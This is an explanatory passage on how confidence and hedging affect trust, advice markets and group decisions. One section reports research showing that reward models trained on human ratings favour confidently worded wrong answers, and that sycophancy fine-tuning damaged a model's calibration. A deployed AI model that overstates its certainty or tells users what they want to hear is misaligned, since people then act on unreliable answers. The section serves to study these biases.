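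Reporters can make scientists seem divided by quoting one from each side, even if nearly all of them agree. Gustafson and Rice mention campaigns that presented the science on tobacco and climate change as unsettled. If disagreement reduces trust, such campaigns can work without persuading anyone that the opposite claim is true.

Who raises the doubts may also matter, but the evidence conflicts. The 2019 review describes two studies of news stories, both by Jensen and colleagues. In one, readers trusted scientists and journalists more when the scientists themselves disclosed the uncertainty in their work. In the other, readers trusted the medical profession more when outside researchers raised it.

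### When the findings change

Almost all of these studies measure trust right after people read a message. If admitting uncertainty has a benefit, it may come later, when new evidence contradicts what the speaker said. Some experts think officials lost trust during the pandemic because they overstated what they knew and then had to change their advice, according to *Uncertainty, Science, and Public Health Communication* (2024), Undark's interview with Charlotte Dries, who studies the subject.

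Dries and her colleagues tested this idea in *When evidence changes* (2024). They showed 800 people a fictional announcement in which a public health authority said a new COVID-19 vaccine had no link to heart muscle inflammation. In one version the authority expressed no uncertainty. In another it said the finding was uncertain but gave no reason. In the other two it explained that the finding was uncertain because the estimate was imprecise or because the data did not cover all patients. Participants rated how trustworthy the authority was, then learned that new data did show a link, and rated it again.

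Trust fell less when the authority had admitted uncertainty at the start. Explaining the reason for the uncertainty did not appear to do any harm. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, a 2025 review, reports a similar result from Batteux and colleagues. When a vaccine proved less effective than a government representative had said, people lost less trust if the original message had conveyed uncertainty.

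These results fit what happened to the mock witnesses and advisors who were confidently wrong. An authority that states a finding flatly implies that it has strong evidence, and a reversal suggests that it didn't. If it admitted from the start that the data were incomplete, it had already warned people that the finding might change.

An authority can weigh this protection against any initial loss of trust. Suppose, with invented figures, that admitting uncertainty lowers trust by 0.1 points immediately but prevents a loss of 0.5 points if the finding is overturned. Admitting it then preserves more trust on average if the chance of a reversal is above 20%. If the initial loss is close to zero, as the meta-analysis by Dries and colleagues suggests, even a small chance of a reversal is enough.

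But the experiment measured trust in the authority, not willingness to be vaccinated. An early caveat could lead some people to put off a vaccine that later proves safe, which would be a harm even if the authority's reputation improved. An authority could also abuse the caveat by attaching it to every claim so that no reversal would be embarrassing. People would then have no way to tell its firm findings from its shaky ones, so the caveat is useful only if the authority leaves it out when the evidence is strong.

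### Labels such as "epistemic status: 60%"

Some bloggers state their uncertainty at the top of an essay, in a note such as "epistemic status: 60%". The note is meant to keep readers from being more confident in the argument than the author is.

Ezra Klein, a *New York Times* columnist and co-founder of the news site Vox, doubts that putting a label admitting uncertainty on an article works. In a podcast interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he described such a label sitting on top of "5,000 words of super aggressive argumentation". He wondered whether it makes readers careful, or whether they conclude that the author is admirably rational and self-critical and then believe every word. He named the blogger Scott Alexander as an example but said many people do the same.

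Klein has the same worry about numbers in general. He likes the philosopher Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* includes a table of the chances of various catastrophes, and he thinks giving numbers can impose some discipline. But he believes many readers find "1 in 30" much more convincing than "a low but real chance", even when no data support the number. He recalled that the economist Larry Summers used to ask colleagues in government what probability they put on their claims, and they would answer with figures "out of thin air".

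Klein offers no measurements, but the experiments make his suspicion plausible. Gaertig and Simmons found that people like advisors who give probabilities, and Palmeira and Heath found that reflective people see moderate confidence as a sign of expertise. An author who writes "60%" may well seem more expert than one who gives no figure. In those experiments, however, the number was part of the advice, and no participant had to combine a modest number with a long, forceful argument.

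Readers have good reason to trust an author more for writing "60%" if the author is right 60% of the time when doing so. The label backfires if it makes readers believe the claim more than they would have without it. Suppose that readers of an unlabelled essay become 75% sure of its conclusion. The label works if it lowers that to 65%, even while raising their opinion of the author, but Klein is right if it raises their confidence in the conclusion to 85%. An experimenter could test this by giving people the same essay with and without the label, and asking them separately about the author, the conclusion and how much they would bet on it.

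An author can honestly sound sure in every paragraph and still label the whole argument 60% likely to be right. If the argument has five independent steps and the author is 90% sure of each, the chance that all five are right is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. But readers meet the steps one at a time and may never multiply the probabilities. Naming the weakest step in the label would at least give them something to check.

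## Does rewarding confidence make speakers overconfident?

Ana's colleagues usually follow her when she says "definitely", and she keeps saying it. They may have taught her to overstate by ignoring her when she hedged, or she may always have talked this way. An office that promotes people who sound sure will also end up with managers who sound surer, even if none of them has changed how they talk. To separate these explanations, researchers have to change the reward and see whether similar speakers talk differently.

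### Advisors who compete for buyers

Radzevick and Moore (2011) tested this in *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, using experiments where people sold advice. In the first, advisors competed with other sellers, and in the second, each advisor had one customer and no rivals. Advisors were overconfident in both, which helped them sell, but they were more overconfident when they had rivals. In a third experiment, competition increased overconfidence even when some advisors were better than others.

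Two accounts describe an experiment, apparently part of the same work, that Moore presented in 2009. Volunteers earned money by guessing people's weights from photographs, and before each guess they bought advice from one of four advisors. Ariely (2009), in *We're Swayed by Confidence More than Expertise*, explains that buyers could see the percentages each advisor had assigned, but not the weight ranges they applied to. One advisor might put 70% on one ten-pound range and 15% on each of two others, while a more confident one put 100% on a single range. Buyers tended to choose the more confident advisors, and over the rounds the advice became more precise but no more accurate.

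This escalation disappeared when buyers faced a single advisor and only had to decide whether to buy, according to Crossing Wall Street's *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise*, which reposts a *New Scientist* report. Rivals would give advisors a reason to exaggerate. Suppose a buyer wants an advisor who is at least 60% sure. Without competition, an advisor who is 60% sure can say so and make the sale. If a rival says "70%", the first advisor has to say "75%" to win the buyer back, and the two can keep raising their claims until both say they are certain. In later rounds, buyers tended to avoid advisors who had been wrong, but their preference for confidence outweighed this.

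Moore and Bazerman (2022), in *Leadership & overconfidence*, think that politicians get into a similar "arms race", in which each candidate tries to sound surer than the others and voters learn less and less from how sure anyone sounds. They cite an analysis in which the more optimistic candidate won nine out of ten US presidential elections. But as they point out, a candidate who is already likely to win has good reason to be optimistic, so the analysis doesn't show that optimism wins votes.

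In one experiment, Tenney, Logg and Moore told some people that they had done very well on a maths test and others that they had done badly, regardless of how they had really done. Both groups then did about equally well on a second test. Observers knew that the researchers had assigned confidence at random, yet they bet money on the confident group. An audience may therefore back confident people even when it knows their confidence is no sign of skill, because it expects confidence itself to improve performance.

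Van Zant's 2022 research, which consisted of four experiments and a survey of professional advisors, found that advisors overstated their confidence to promote themselves even when listeners punished them for it. So reward from the current listener can't be the only cause, and a listener who objects to overstatement can't count on hearing less of it. Audiences may still be partly to blame, since an advisor who has spent years with clients who reward certainty could keep up the habit with a client who dislikes it.

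Reputation can restrain advisors in some markets. In the laboratory experiments in *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021), advisors gave little self-serving advice when they built reputations that clients used to choose between them. Those experiments studied biased advice rather than overstated confidence, which reputation may not restrain in the same way. An advisor who wants a reputation for honesty should avoid biased advice, but one who wants a reputation for competence may be reluctant to admit ignorance. As Sah and colleagues note, many professional advisors are also paid when people buy or follow their advice, whether or not it is accurate.

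### Why experts avoid saying "I don't know"

*I Don't Know* (Backus and Little, 2018) presents a mathematical model of why experts bluff. It opens with a story about the basketball executive Daryl Morey, who once interviewed for a job at the consulting firm McKinsey and was told that he wasn't certain enough in his opinions. When he answered that this was because he wasn't certain, the interviewers replied that clients were paying half a million dollars a year, so he had to be sure.

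In the model, a client asks an expert a question with two possible answers, such as whether a new policy will work. The client doesn't know two things:

- The expert may be good or bad. Bad experts never know the answer.
- The question may be answerable or unanswerable. Good experts know the answer if the question is answerable. If it isn't, they can tell that nobody could know.

The expert either gives an answer or says "I don't know", and the client acts on that response. Later the client judges how likely the expert is to be good, and the expert cares mainly about this judgment. It can depend on what the client has been able to check by then.

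Suppose that half of 100 experts are good, 40% of questions are answerable, and the answer is equally likely to be yes or no. If everyone is honest, 20 good experts know the answer and give it. The other 80 experts say "I don't know", and 30 of them are good, so a client who hears "I don't know" should put the chance that the expert is good at 37.5%.

Suppose one of the 80 experts who don't know the answer guesses, and the client can check only whether the answer was right. Half the time the guess is right, and the client mistakes the guesser for an expert who knew, and so puts the chance that the expert is good at 100%. When the guess is wrong, the client learns only that the expert didn't know, and puts the chance at 37.5%, the same as if the expert had admitted it. Guessing therefore earns an average estimate of about 69%, compared with 37.5% for honesty, so checking predictions doesn't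 get experts to admit ignorance.

Backus and Little argue that a client can't credibly threaten to treat every wrong guess as proof of incompetence. A good expert with an unanswerable question is in the same position as a bad expert, because neither knows the answer and both are equally likely to guess it. They assume that people in the same position act alike, so the client can't tell from a wrong guess which kind of expert made it. Without this assumption, honesty is sometimes possible. In this example, though, even the harshest threat would fail, because a guesser who lost all credibility when wrong would still average 50% credibility.

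Once everyone bluffs, the client hears 100 definite answers, of which 60 are right. The client should give each answer a 60% chance of being true, which gives an average Brier penalty of 0.24. If the experts were honest, the average penalty would be 0.20, because the client could trust their 20 definite answers completely and would know that the other 80 cases were toss-ups.

Suppose the client can also find out afterwards whether the question was answerable. Good experts then have an excuse for saying "I don't know" to an unanswerable question, and the client can reasonably conclude that anyone who answers it is bad. Bad experts can't tell which questions are answerable, so they risk embarrassment whether they answer or not. The table shows the average probability the client will assign to the expert being good, if all the other experts are honest.

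| What the client checks | Expert who doesn't know the answer | Says "I don't know" | Guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer was right | Good or bad | 37.5% | 69% |
| Also whether the question was answerable | Good | 50% | 0% |
| Also whether the question was answerable | Bad | 30% | 20% |

With both checks, even bad experts do better by admitting ignorance, though this depends on how many questions are answerable. If 60% were, a bad expert would average 20% by admitting ignorance and 30% by guessing, so some bad experts would guess. Good experts would still admit when they didn't know.

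Checking only whether the question was answerable can also keep experts honest, provided they care at least slightly about the client's decision. Otherwise, experts who knew the answer would have no reason to reveal it. If half of the experts are good, all of them can be honest as long as no more than a third of questions are answerable. In the example, 40% are answerable, so some bad experts would bluff.

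The clients in this model want the truth and draw reasonable conclusions from what they see. But good experts know more answers than bad ones, so admitting ignorance makes an expert look worse. An audience can therefore lead experts to overstate what they know, even if it doesn't prefer confidence for its own sake and isn't fooled on average.

Clients who can't answer a question themselves usually can't tell whether it is answerable. Backus and Little suggest having other experts judge this, as in peer review. Suppose a company asks an economist how many customers it would lose by raising its prices, but its sales records can't settle the question. Another economist can see this without redoing the work. Later events sometimes show that a question was unanswerable, as when an election is so close that nobody could reasonably have called it. Backus and Little conclude that companies with many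 hard questions may do better to have experts manage other experts than to judge experts by results alone. The reviewers would need to be competent and have no reason of their own to call a question answerable, such as wanting to sell the next study.

The model covers only experts who know they are bluffing. It doesn't explain why the contestants in Munich privately became more confident before an interview, or why people overrate their own knowledge when no client is listening.

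### Training language models on ratings

Researchers rarely know exactly what rewards a human speaker has had, but developers choose much of the reward for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a second program, called a reward model, to score answers by how likely people are to prefer them. They then adjust the language model so its answers score higher. If confident wording raises the score, the language model should learn to use more of it, even when its answers are wrong.

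*The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that rewarding confidence does make language models overconfident, because raters mark down answers that admit uncertainty. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reward models, which are trained to predict such ratings, also penalize hedging. It gave five of them the same answers with and without the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". A sensible reward model should score a direct right answer highest, then a hedged right answer, then a hedged wrong answer, and a direct wrong answer lowest. But all five tended to score wrong answers higher when they were direct than when they were hedged. When the right answers were hedged, the models' accuracy at picking them over wrong ones fell by an average of 22.6%.

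The reward models did hold some information about when a hedge was justified, but a general bias towards directness hid it. Fein and colleagues identified the pattern in each model's internal activity that distinguished hedged answers from direct ones, and removed it. Each model then tended to score direct answers higher on questions where it had picked the right answer, and hedged answers higher where it had picked a wrong one.

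Other scoring systems favour hedging. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined a large set of answers to questions about images, rated by an AI model instead of people. Among pairs of similar length, the preferred answers contained 1.48 times as many hedges as the rejected ones. "Appears to be" and similar phrases occurred 381 times in preferred answers and 206 times in rejected ones. The type of hedge may explain part of the difference from the previous study. "The man appears to be waiting" is a careful description of a photograph. Someone who says "I'm not entirely sure" is admitting a gap in their own knowledge, and such admissions also hurt human advisors in Gaertig and Simmons's experiments.

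Developers may even have to discourage hedging. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) describes a method for training image-captioning models that penalises excessive hedging, so that a model can't raise its score by hedging everything. The number of hedges allowed depends on the caption's length. One hedge over the limit cuts the reward by about 10%, and five cut it by about 39%. So training can push a model towards too much confidence or too little, depending on what the score rewards.

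It is harder to establish how such training changes calibration. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a collapse in calibration after a model was rewarded for using words such as "certainly", "definitely" and "no doubt". But the main reward was for sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear, and the list of confident words also included "yes", "correct" and "right", which express agreement as much as certainty. The collapse therefore can't be attributed to the reward for confidence alone.

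A model can also sound too confident even when the probabilities it states on request are about right on average. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) studied a game in which a person tells an AI model which of 24 similar puzzle pieces to place. GPT-4.1 placed the right piece 53% of the time. The probabilities it computed while choosing a piece implied 97% confidence on average, but when the researchers separately asked it how likely each piece was to be right, it gave its chosen piece a 55% chance on average. That average was close to its accuracy, but the individual estimates were only a weak guide to which placements were wrong. GPT-4.1 conveyed little of this doubt to the person giving instructions. It and two newer models almost never hedged, and they asked for clarification on between 3.5% and 16.7% of instructions.

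Models also differ a great deal in how well their stated confidence matches their accuracy. Ulmer and colleagues tested five commercial models and found gaps of up to 44 percentage points between the two. In some cases, boosters and hedges matched accuracy perfectly, and in others the model was more often wrong when it sounded surer. If training on ratings always had the same effect on confidence, the results should have been more alike.

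### How people respond to a model's confidence

How people react to an AI's stated confidence matters because users act on its answers and user ratings can shape later models. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues had 184 people solve 20 logic puzzles, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI system that was right half the time. The system labelled its confidence high, medium or low. On some puzzles it gave right answers with high confidence or wrong ones with low confidence, and on others it did the reverse.

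Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after advice with suitable labels, but by only 2 points after advice with misleading ones. Their ratings of how useful the advice was, on a four-point scale, barely reflected this:

| Advice | Average usefulness rating |
|---|---|
| High confidence | 2.48 |
| Low confidence | 1.87 |
| Confidence suited the answer | 2.21 |
| Confidence was misleading | 2.09 |

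The gap in ratings between high and low confidence was about five times the gap between suitable and misleading confidence. Training a model on ratings like these would mostly reward it for sounding sure. However, every participant saw the same advice on each puzzle, so some of these differences may come from the puzzles.

A confident tone doesn't always earn better ratings. In *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), 800 people each read one AI-written explanation of a moral judgment about a picture. The researchers planted errors in many of the explanations and varied the tone by adding phrases such as "without doubt" or "perhaps". A confident tone made people less likely to report an error. The researchers estimated that someone with a 50% chance of reporting one after a neutral explanation would have about a 38% chance after a confident one. But the tone hardly changed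 how much people agreed with the judgment or said they trusted the system.

Confidence could still distort training in this case by making raters more likely to overlook errors, which they then can't mark down. Similarly, participants in Sah and colleagues' study paid for fewer checks on confident advisors.

A hedge might prompt people to look more carefully, but only if it appears in the right place. Poelitz and colleagues showed 210 people recorded exchanges from the puzzle game and asked whether they would accept each placement. One group could see the board, but the others saw only what the model wrote. People who read only its original messages accepted 78% of wrong placements and 79% of right ones, so the messages didn't help them tell the two apart.

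Other participants also read an exact description of the piece the model had placed, and the researchers added hedges for some of these participants. For one group, they used the correct answers to hedge only the wrong placements. For another, they added hedges wherever the model's probabilities suggested doubt, which put 29 hedges on wrong placements and 13 on right ones. The table shows how often people accepted the hedged placements, compared with people who saw the same placements without hedges.

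| Hedged placements | Accepted without the hedge | Accepted with the hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, chosen by the researchers | 59% | 34% |
| Wrong, chosen from the model's probabilities | 57% | 41% |
| Right, chosen from the model's probabilities | 87% | 49% |

People who saw the researchers' hedges accepted right placements 37 percentage points more often than wrong ones, compared with 21 points for people who saw descriptions without hedges and 10 points for people who saw the model's own hedges. The study was too small to show that the model's hedges were worse than none, but there was no sign that they helped. Participants acted on the doubt these hedges expressed, even when the model had placed the right piece.

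Rewarding a speaker for hedging more often therefore won't help listeners unless the speaker can tell which claims are doubtful. Even a speaker who can tell may fail to convey that doubt to listeners. Poelitz and colleagues cite *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers and colleagues, 2025) for the point that even well-calibrated estimates need to be communicated effectively.

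### How far the case carries over to human speakers

The research on language models supports the idea that rewards can produce overconfidence without vanity or a desire for status. If developers adjust a system to score higher on a measure that rewards sounding sure, the system can come to sound surer than its accuracy warrants. People also repeat what has worked for them, so an analyst whose firm keeps choosing the boldest forecast could drift towards bold forecasts without deciding to mislead anyone.

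But people get their rewards from audiences that want different things, while a reward model scores every answer the same way. Palmeira and Heath found that reflective listeners often take high confidence as a sign of incompetence, and confident speakers can lose credibility when listeners see clear evidence that they were wrong. Someone who boasts to one group and is laughed at by another may learn to talk differently to each, which would make their confidence hard to interpret but not always too high.

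Ulmer and colleagues point out that people also hedge out of politeness or to avoid blame, whereas a language model's wording depends on its training and the conversation so far. An employee trained to match their stated confidence to their accuracy would still have reason to be tactful with a manager.

In *Overconfidence in people and LLMs*, Moore (2026) planned to compare people and language models directly. Both would assign a probability to each of a range of possible answers, and too narrow a spread would count as overconfidence. This would show whether their errors are similar in size, but not whether they have the same cause. To find out whether rewards affect people as they do models, researchers could pay one group of advisors whenever a client chose them and another by Brier score, then ask both for private estimates on new questions. If the first group had only learned to overstate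 their confidence to clients, their private estimates should be as well calibrated as the second group's. If the reward had changed what they believed, they would be overconfident in private too.

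## Do groups decide better by following their most confident members?

If Ana thinks a restaurant is open and Ben thinks it's shut, a vote between them will tie. They could toss a coin, follow the one with the better record, or follow whoever is more confident this time. Confidence has an advantage over past records because it can reflect what someone knows about the case at hand. Ana may know the town better, but Ben may have walked past the restaurant this morning, and his confidence could show that he is the one to follow today.

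### Pairs who judge faint signals

Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010), in *Optimally interacting minds*, tested how well pairs decide together. Both people saw two very brief displays, each with six striped patches. In one display, a single patch had slightly stronger contrast than the rest. Each person decided alone which display contained the odd patch. If they disagreed, they talked until they settled on an answer.

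The researchers measured the sensitivity of each person's answers and of each pair's joint answers, meaning how reliably the answers tracked small differences in contrast. In the first experiment, the members of each of the 15 pairs had similar sensitivity, and the pairs did better on average than their better members.

The model that best fitted the results assumes that partners share only how confident they are:

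pair's sensitivity = (first member's sensitivity + second member's sensitivity) ÷ √2

The √2 comes from how noise adds. Each person's vision is a little unreliable, and their confidence depends on how strong the signal looks compared with that unreliability. When partners disagree, the surer one prevails, which amounts to adding their two readings. The signals add in full, but independent errors partly cancel, so two equal amounts of noise add up to only √2 times one amount.

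The table gives worked examples for two pairs. The accuracy figures are for a difference in contrast that the better member of each pair judges correctly 75% of the time.

| Members' sensitivities | Pair's sensitivity | Members' accuracy | Pair's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0.8 | 1.27 | 75% and 71% | 80% |
| 1 and 0.3 | 0.92 | 75% and 58% | 73% |

A pair gains from working together if the weaker member is more than about 41% (√2 − 1) as sensitive as the stronger one, and loses below that threshold.

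The second pair loses even though both members report their confidence accurately. Suppose Ben has poor eyesight and is fairly sure that the odd patch was in the first display, while Ana has sharp eyesight and slightly favours the second. A difference large enough for Ben to notice would have been obvious to Ana, so Ben is probably wrong. If they compare only how sure they are, they still choose Ben's answer. If they could also tell each other how reliable their eyesight is, and used this correctly, the pair's sensitivity would be √(1² + 0.3²) = 1.04, and a weak partner would never make the pair less sensitive than its better member.

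In the second experiment, Bahrami and colleagues secretly made the displays harder to see for one member, both or neither. The 11 pairs benefited from deciding together when both members had equally clear displays, but not reliably when one member's display was harder to see. When one member was less than 40% as sensitive as the other, the pair usually did worse than its better member. Pairs with unequal evidence did better in the experiments by Pulford and colleagues, where the worse-informed partner usually felt less sure.

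Two further experiments tested whether pairs benefited from talking or from learning who was right. In one, 14 pairs saw each other's answers and learned the correct ones but couldn't talk, and they did no better than their more accurate members. In the other, 11 different pairs could talk but never learned the correct answers, and they again did better than their more accurate members. Knowing who was usually right therefore didn't make up for not hearing how sure each person was on that round. These were small experiments on a single visual task, and participants had nothing to gain by bluffing.

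### Questions that most people get wrong

Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, had 38 people do the same kind of visual task alone, without any conversation, and state their confidence in each answer. He rescaled everyone's confidence to have the same average and spread, so that a person who always sounded sure would not have their answer chosen every time. He then matched the people into 19 imaginary pairs and, for each question, picked the answer of the more confident member.

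In 18 of the 19 pairs, using the more confident partner's answer to each question produced more correct answers than the better partner gave alone. Using the most confident answer from groups of three raised accuracy to 71.9%, compared with 69.9% for pairs.

Koriat then asked people which of two lines was longer or which of two shapes was larger, and included many questions that most people get wrong. The table shows the percentage of right answers. The "better" member is the one with the higher overall score, who sometimes did worse on one kind of question.

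| Questions | Better member | Worse member | Surer answer | Less sure answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd patch | 67.8 | 67.0 | 69.9 | 64.9 |
| Lines, most people right | 81.6 | 80.6 | 85.0 | 77.1 |
| Lines, most people wrong | 25.0 | 26.3 | 17.1 | 34.2 |
| Shapes, most people right | 83.3 | 84.6 | 86.7 | 81.3 |
| Shapes, most people wrong | 28.1 | 24.1 | 22.5 | 29.7 |

On the questions that most people got wrong, picking the surer member's answer was worse than relying on either member alone. Something similar happens with general knowledge. When two people disagree, the surer one is more likely to be right about whether the capital of Norway is Oslo or Copenhagen, but more likely to be wrong about whether the capital of Australia is Canberra or Sydney.

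Koriat's explanation is that people are more confident in popular answers, even when they don't know what others have said. People answer by recalling a few clues, and they feel surer when more of the clues agree. Because they share much of their knowledge, they draw on similar clues. Suppose 70% of the clues about Australia's capital point to Sydney, and each person recalls five at random and goes with the majority. About 84% of people will choose Sydney, and on average 77% of their clues will support it. The other 16% will choose Canberra, but on average only 64% of their clues will support it, so they will feel less sure even though they are right.

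Following the more confident person can still be a sensible habit. In the line and shape tasks combined, it was 3.4 percentage points more accurate than the better member on questions that most people got right, and 6.7 points less accurate on the others. It therefore improves accuracy overall if at least two thirds of the questions are ones that most people get right, and Koriat thinks that most everyday questions are. But a group with one important decision can't rely on an average over many questions. It could ask whether something might mislead everyone in the same way, as Sydney's fame does.

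In another study, Koriat asked people the same questions twice, a week apart, and picked the answer each person had been surer of. This also helped on questions that most people got right, but only by 1.3 points. People tended to repeat their own mistakes, whereas two people's answers were nearly independent. So a confident second opinion helps less when it comes from someone who thinks like the first person.

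### Equal weight and matched confidence

Confidence can help a group only if members respond to real differences in what people know. In 2015, Mahmoodi and colleagues compared the weight people gave a partner's opinion with the weight that would have served the pair best. Partners in Denmark, Iran and China gave each other's opinions nearly equal weight, however much they differed in skill. They did this even when they got explicit feedback about the difference, and even when they could earn more money by being accurate together. *Making better decisions in groups*, a 2017 review, suggests that treating everyone as equal may help people avoid conflict or share responsibility for a difficult decision.

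Politely giving everyone an equal say can make a group's decisions worse. Suppose that one member of a group of five is right 90% of the time and the other four are right 60% of the time, all independently. An equal vote will be right 79% of the time, so the group would do better to let the best member decide alone. In theory, the ideal weight for each vote is the logarithm of the odds that the voter is right. The best member's vote then has a weight of 2.20 and each of the others has a weight of 0.41, so the best member should outvote five such colleagues, but not six. Marshall, Brown and Radford (2017) argue in *Individual confidence-weighting and group decision-making* that theory of this kind also applies to animals that pool what they know about when to move or whether a predator is near.

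In 2017 Bang and colleagues found that partners also match their stated confidence, so that each expresses certainty and doubt about as often as the other. Suppose Ana and Ben are equally good judges, but Ana's confidence runs from 80% to 100% and Ben's from 50% to 70%. If they compare the raw numbers, Ana will win every disagreement. Once they match, whoever is surer than usual will win. Koriat got the same result by rescaling confidence.

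But Ana may have given higher numbers because she is the better judge, and matching would then hide this. Bang and colleagues found that matching works well when partners have similar expertise, and still works when neither knows who is better. When their expertise differs, matching can mislead them about whose answer is more likely to be right. *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* (2026) reviews more recent research that also describes partners' ratings drifting towards each other over repeated rounds.

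Matching can't correct an error that both partners share. In *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* (2025), Blanchard and colleagues found that working together increased decision errors more among overconfident pairs than among underconfident or well-calibrated ones.

### How overconfidence spreads

Partners may share an error because one picked it up from the other. Cheng, Anderson, Tenney and colleagues (2021) tested this in *The Social Transmission of Overconfidence*, with six studies of overplacement, or overrating one's rank.

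In the first study, 104 students guessed strangers' personalities from photographs and estimated how well they had done compared with other students. They then worked on more photographs for 15 minutes with a randomly chosen partner, and again estimated how they had ranked on the first set. Before working together, partners were no more alike in how much they overrated themselves than any two strangers, but afterwards their overrating was moderately correlated (0.32).

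Partners who work together share many experiences, so the second study controlled what people saw. Before guessing people's weights from photographs, 425 participants saw two guesses supposedly made by an earlier participant. These guesses ranked around the 25th percentile for accuracy. In one version, the earlier participant claimed to rank around the 90th percentile, and in another, around the 27th. Everyone could see the true ranks, and a raffle rewarded accurate self-ratings.

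People who saw the overconfident partner later overrated themselves by 15 percentile points, while those who saw the realistic partner underrated themselves by 11. A third group, who saw no partner, rated themselves about right on average, so both overconfidence and modesty had spread from the partners.

The next studies tested how broadly the effect applied. The table shows the average number of percentile points by which people overrated themselves. Negative numbers mean they underrated themselves.

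| Situation | Overconfident partner | Realistic partner |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing weights straight afterwards | 15 | −11 |
| Guessing weights after seeing a person who had seen that partner | 9 | 0 |
| Guessing weights about three days later | 15 | 2 |
| Doing a word puzzle about three days later | −6 | −15 |
| Guessing weights, partner from own university | 14 | −6 |
| Guessing weights, partner from a rival university | 2 | −1 |

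In the second row, 255 new participants saw real answers from people in the earlier study. The fictional partner's influence shrank from 26 points in the earlier study to 9 among the new participants. If each person passed on a third of that influence, the next would be affected by about 3 points, so one overconfident person's influence would soon fade along a chain. But people in an office see the same colleagues every day instead of forming a chain, and several of those colleagues may be overconfident.

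The word puzzle was hard, and most people underrated themselves on it. Seeing an overconfident partner three days earlier made them underrate themselves less. Only about half of the original 404 participants came back for this part.

Another study, with 248 people, added a partner who claimed a high rank and deserved it. This partner raised people's self-ratings about as much as the overconfident one. People evidently copied the partner's confidence whether or not it was justified. They also rated the overconfident partner as the least influential, so they either didn't notice the influence or didn't want to admit it.

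The last two rows of the table come from a study in which 248 students learned that the partner attended either their own university or its biggest football rival. Only the partner from their own university influenced them. The rival's number was just as high, so it is less likely that people were repeating a high number because they had recently seen it.

A group can therefore become more confident without learning anything, and a more realistic group nearby does little to restrain it. But the weight-guessing task probably made people unusually easy to influence, because their self-ratings had almost no connection with their actual rank. Someone who has sold cars for ten years would probably be less swayed by a stranger's boast, because they can also judge their ability by their sales figures.

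### Whether discussion helps

Confident people can sway the rest of a group during discussion, so whether discussion improves the group's judgment should depend on who is confident. Ike Silver, Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock examined 969 face-to-face discussions in two laboratory studies for *Wise teamwork* (2021). Groups estimated quantities, and the researchers compared their accuracy after discussion with the accuracy of averaging the members' first, independent answers.

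The best predictor of whether discussion would help a group was a property called collective calibration, which means that the group's more accurate members are also its more confident ones. Poorly calibrated groups were less likely to benefit from discussion and ended up with less accurate answers.

Suppose three colleagues estimate a 400-mile distance at 390, 500 and 550 miles. Their average is 480, which is 80 miles too high. If discussion gives the most confident person's answer double weight, the error falls to about 58 miles when that person said 390 but grows to about 98 when that person said 550.

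A group could have this kind of calibration even if every member was overconfident, as long as those who knew more were more confident than those who knew less. A manager who makes everyone sound equally modest might remove the differences in confidence that would have shown the group whom to follow.

The finding also explains why advice to "talk it over" has mixed results. But before the answer is known, a group choosing between 390 and 550 usually can't tell whether its most confident member gave the better estimate.

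### The certainty of a crowd

Online, people often learn what a crowd thinks without hearing its reasons. Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects moral opinions in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*. They took 135 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were at fault. They used 54,827 verdicts on these dilemmas to measure how divided the forum was and, with a language model classifying the comments, what share of each side sounded certain.

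They then asked 2,159 people to judge two dilemmas each, showed them one, both or neither of these figures, and asked for their verdict and confidence again. The table shows how often people changed their verdict or became less sure of it.

| What people saw | Gave ground |
|---|---|
| Nothing about other people's views | 5.3% |
| How certain each side was | 10.6% |
| How opinion was divided | 15.9% |
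| Both | 12.1% |

Seeing other people's views also made some participants more confident. Among those whose confidence could still rise, it rose for 21% to 26% of those who had information about the crowd, compared with 8.6% of those who had none.

Among people who saw only the certainty figures, 18.5% yielded when their own side was less certain than the other, compared with 5.3% otherwise. When people could also see how opinion was divided, the other side's certainty was no longer clearly linked to whether they yielded, but they were still less likely to yield when their own side was more certain. Confident allies could help someone in a minority keep a good judgment, or keep them from correcting a bad one.

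The evidence about the effect of certainty is weaker than the evidence about the effect of seeing any crowd information. Chen and colleagues randomized which figures people saw, but each dilemma had its own level of certainty, so other differences between the dilemmas could explain part of the pattern. The study also can't show whether anyone's judgment improved, because the dilemmas have no agreed answers.

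When fewer than about 30% of the forum had taken the minority side, the majority usually sounded more certain too, as Koriat's account would predict. A reader who gives weight to both the size of the majority and its certainty may therefore be partly counting the same evidence twice. Near an even split, either side could be the more certain one, so certainty may add information there that the number of people on each side doesn't.

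### Stubborn members

Some philosophers of science argue that groups benefit from members who are too attached to their own ideas. In "The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity" (2010), Kevin Zollman uses research on stomach ulcers as an example. Some doctors suspected that bacteria caused ulcers, but a large study in 1954 found no bacteria in the stomach, and most researchers dropped the idea. In the 1980s Robin Warren and Barry Marshall showed that bacteria do cause most ulcers. Dropping the idea had been a reasonable response to the evidence, but because almost everyone dropped it, the mistake lasted for decades.

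Zollman simulated scientists who choose between two treatments, use whichever seems better, and learn from their own and their colleagues' results. When everyone saw everyone else's results, the group agreed sooner but was more likely to settle on the worse treatment. The group did better if scientists shared fewer results, or if they started with such strong opinions that early results didn't change their minds. Combining the two remedies backfired because the group then took too long to agree.

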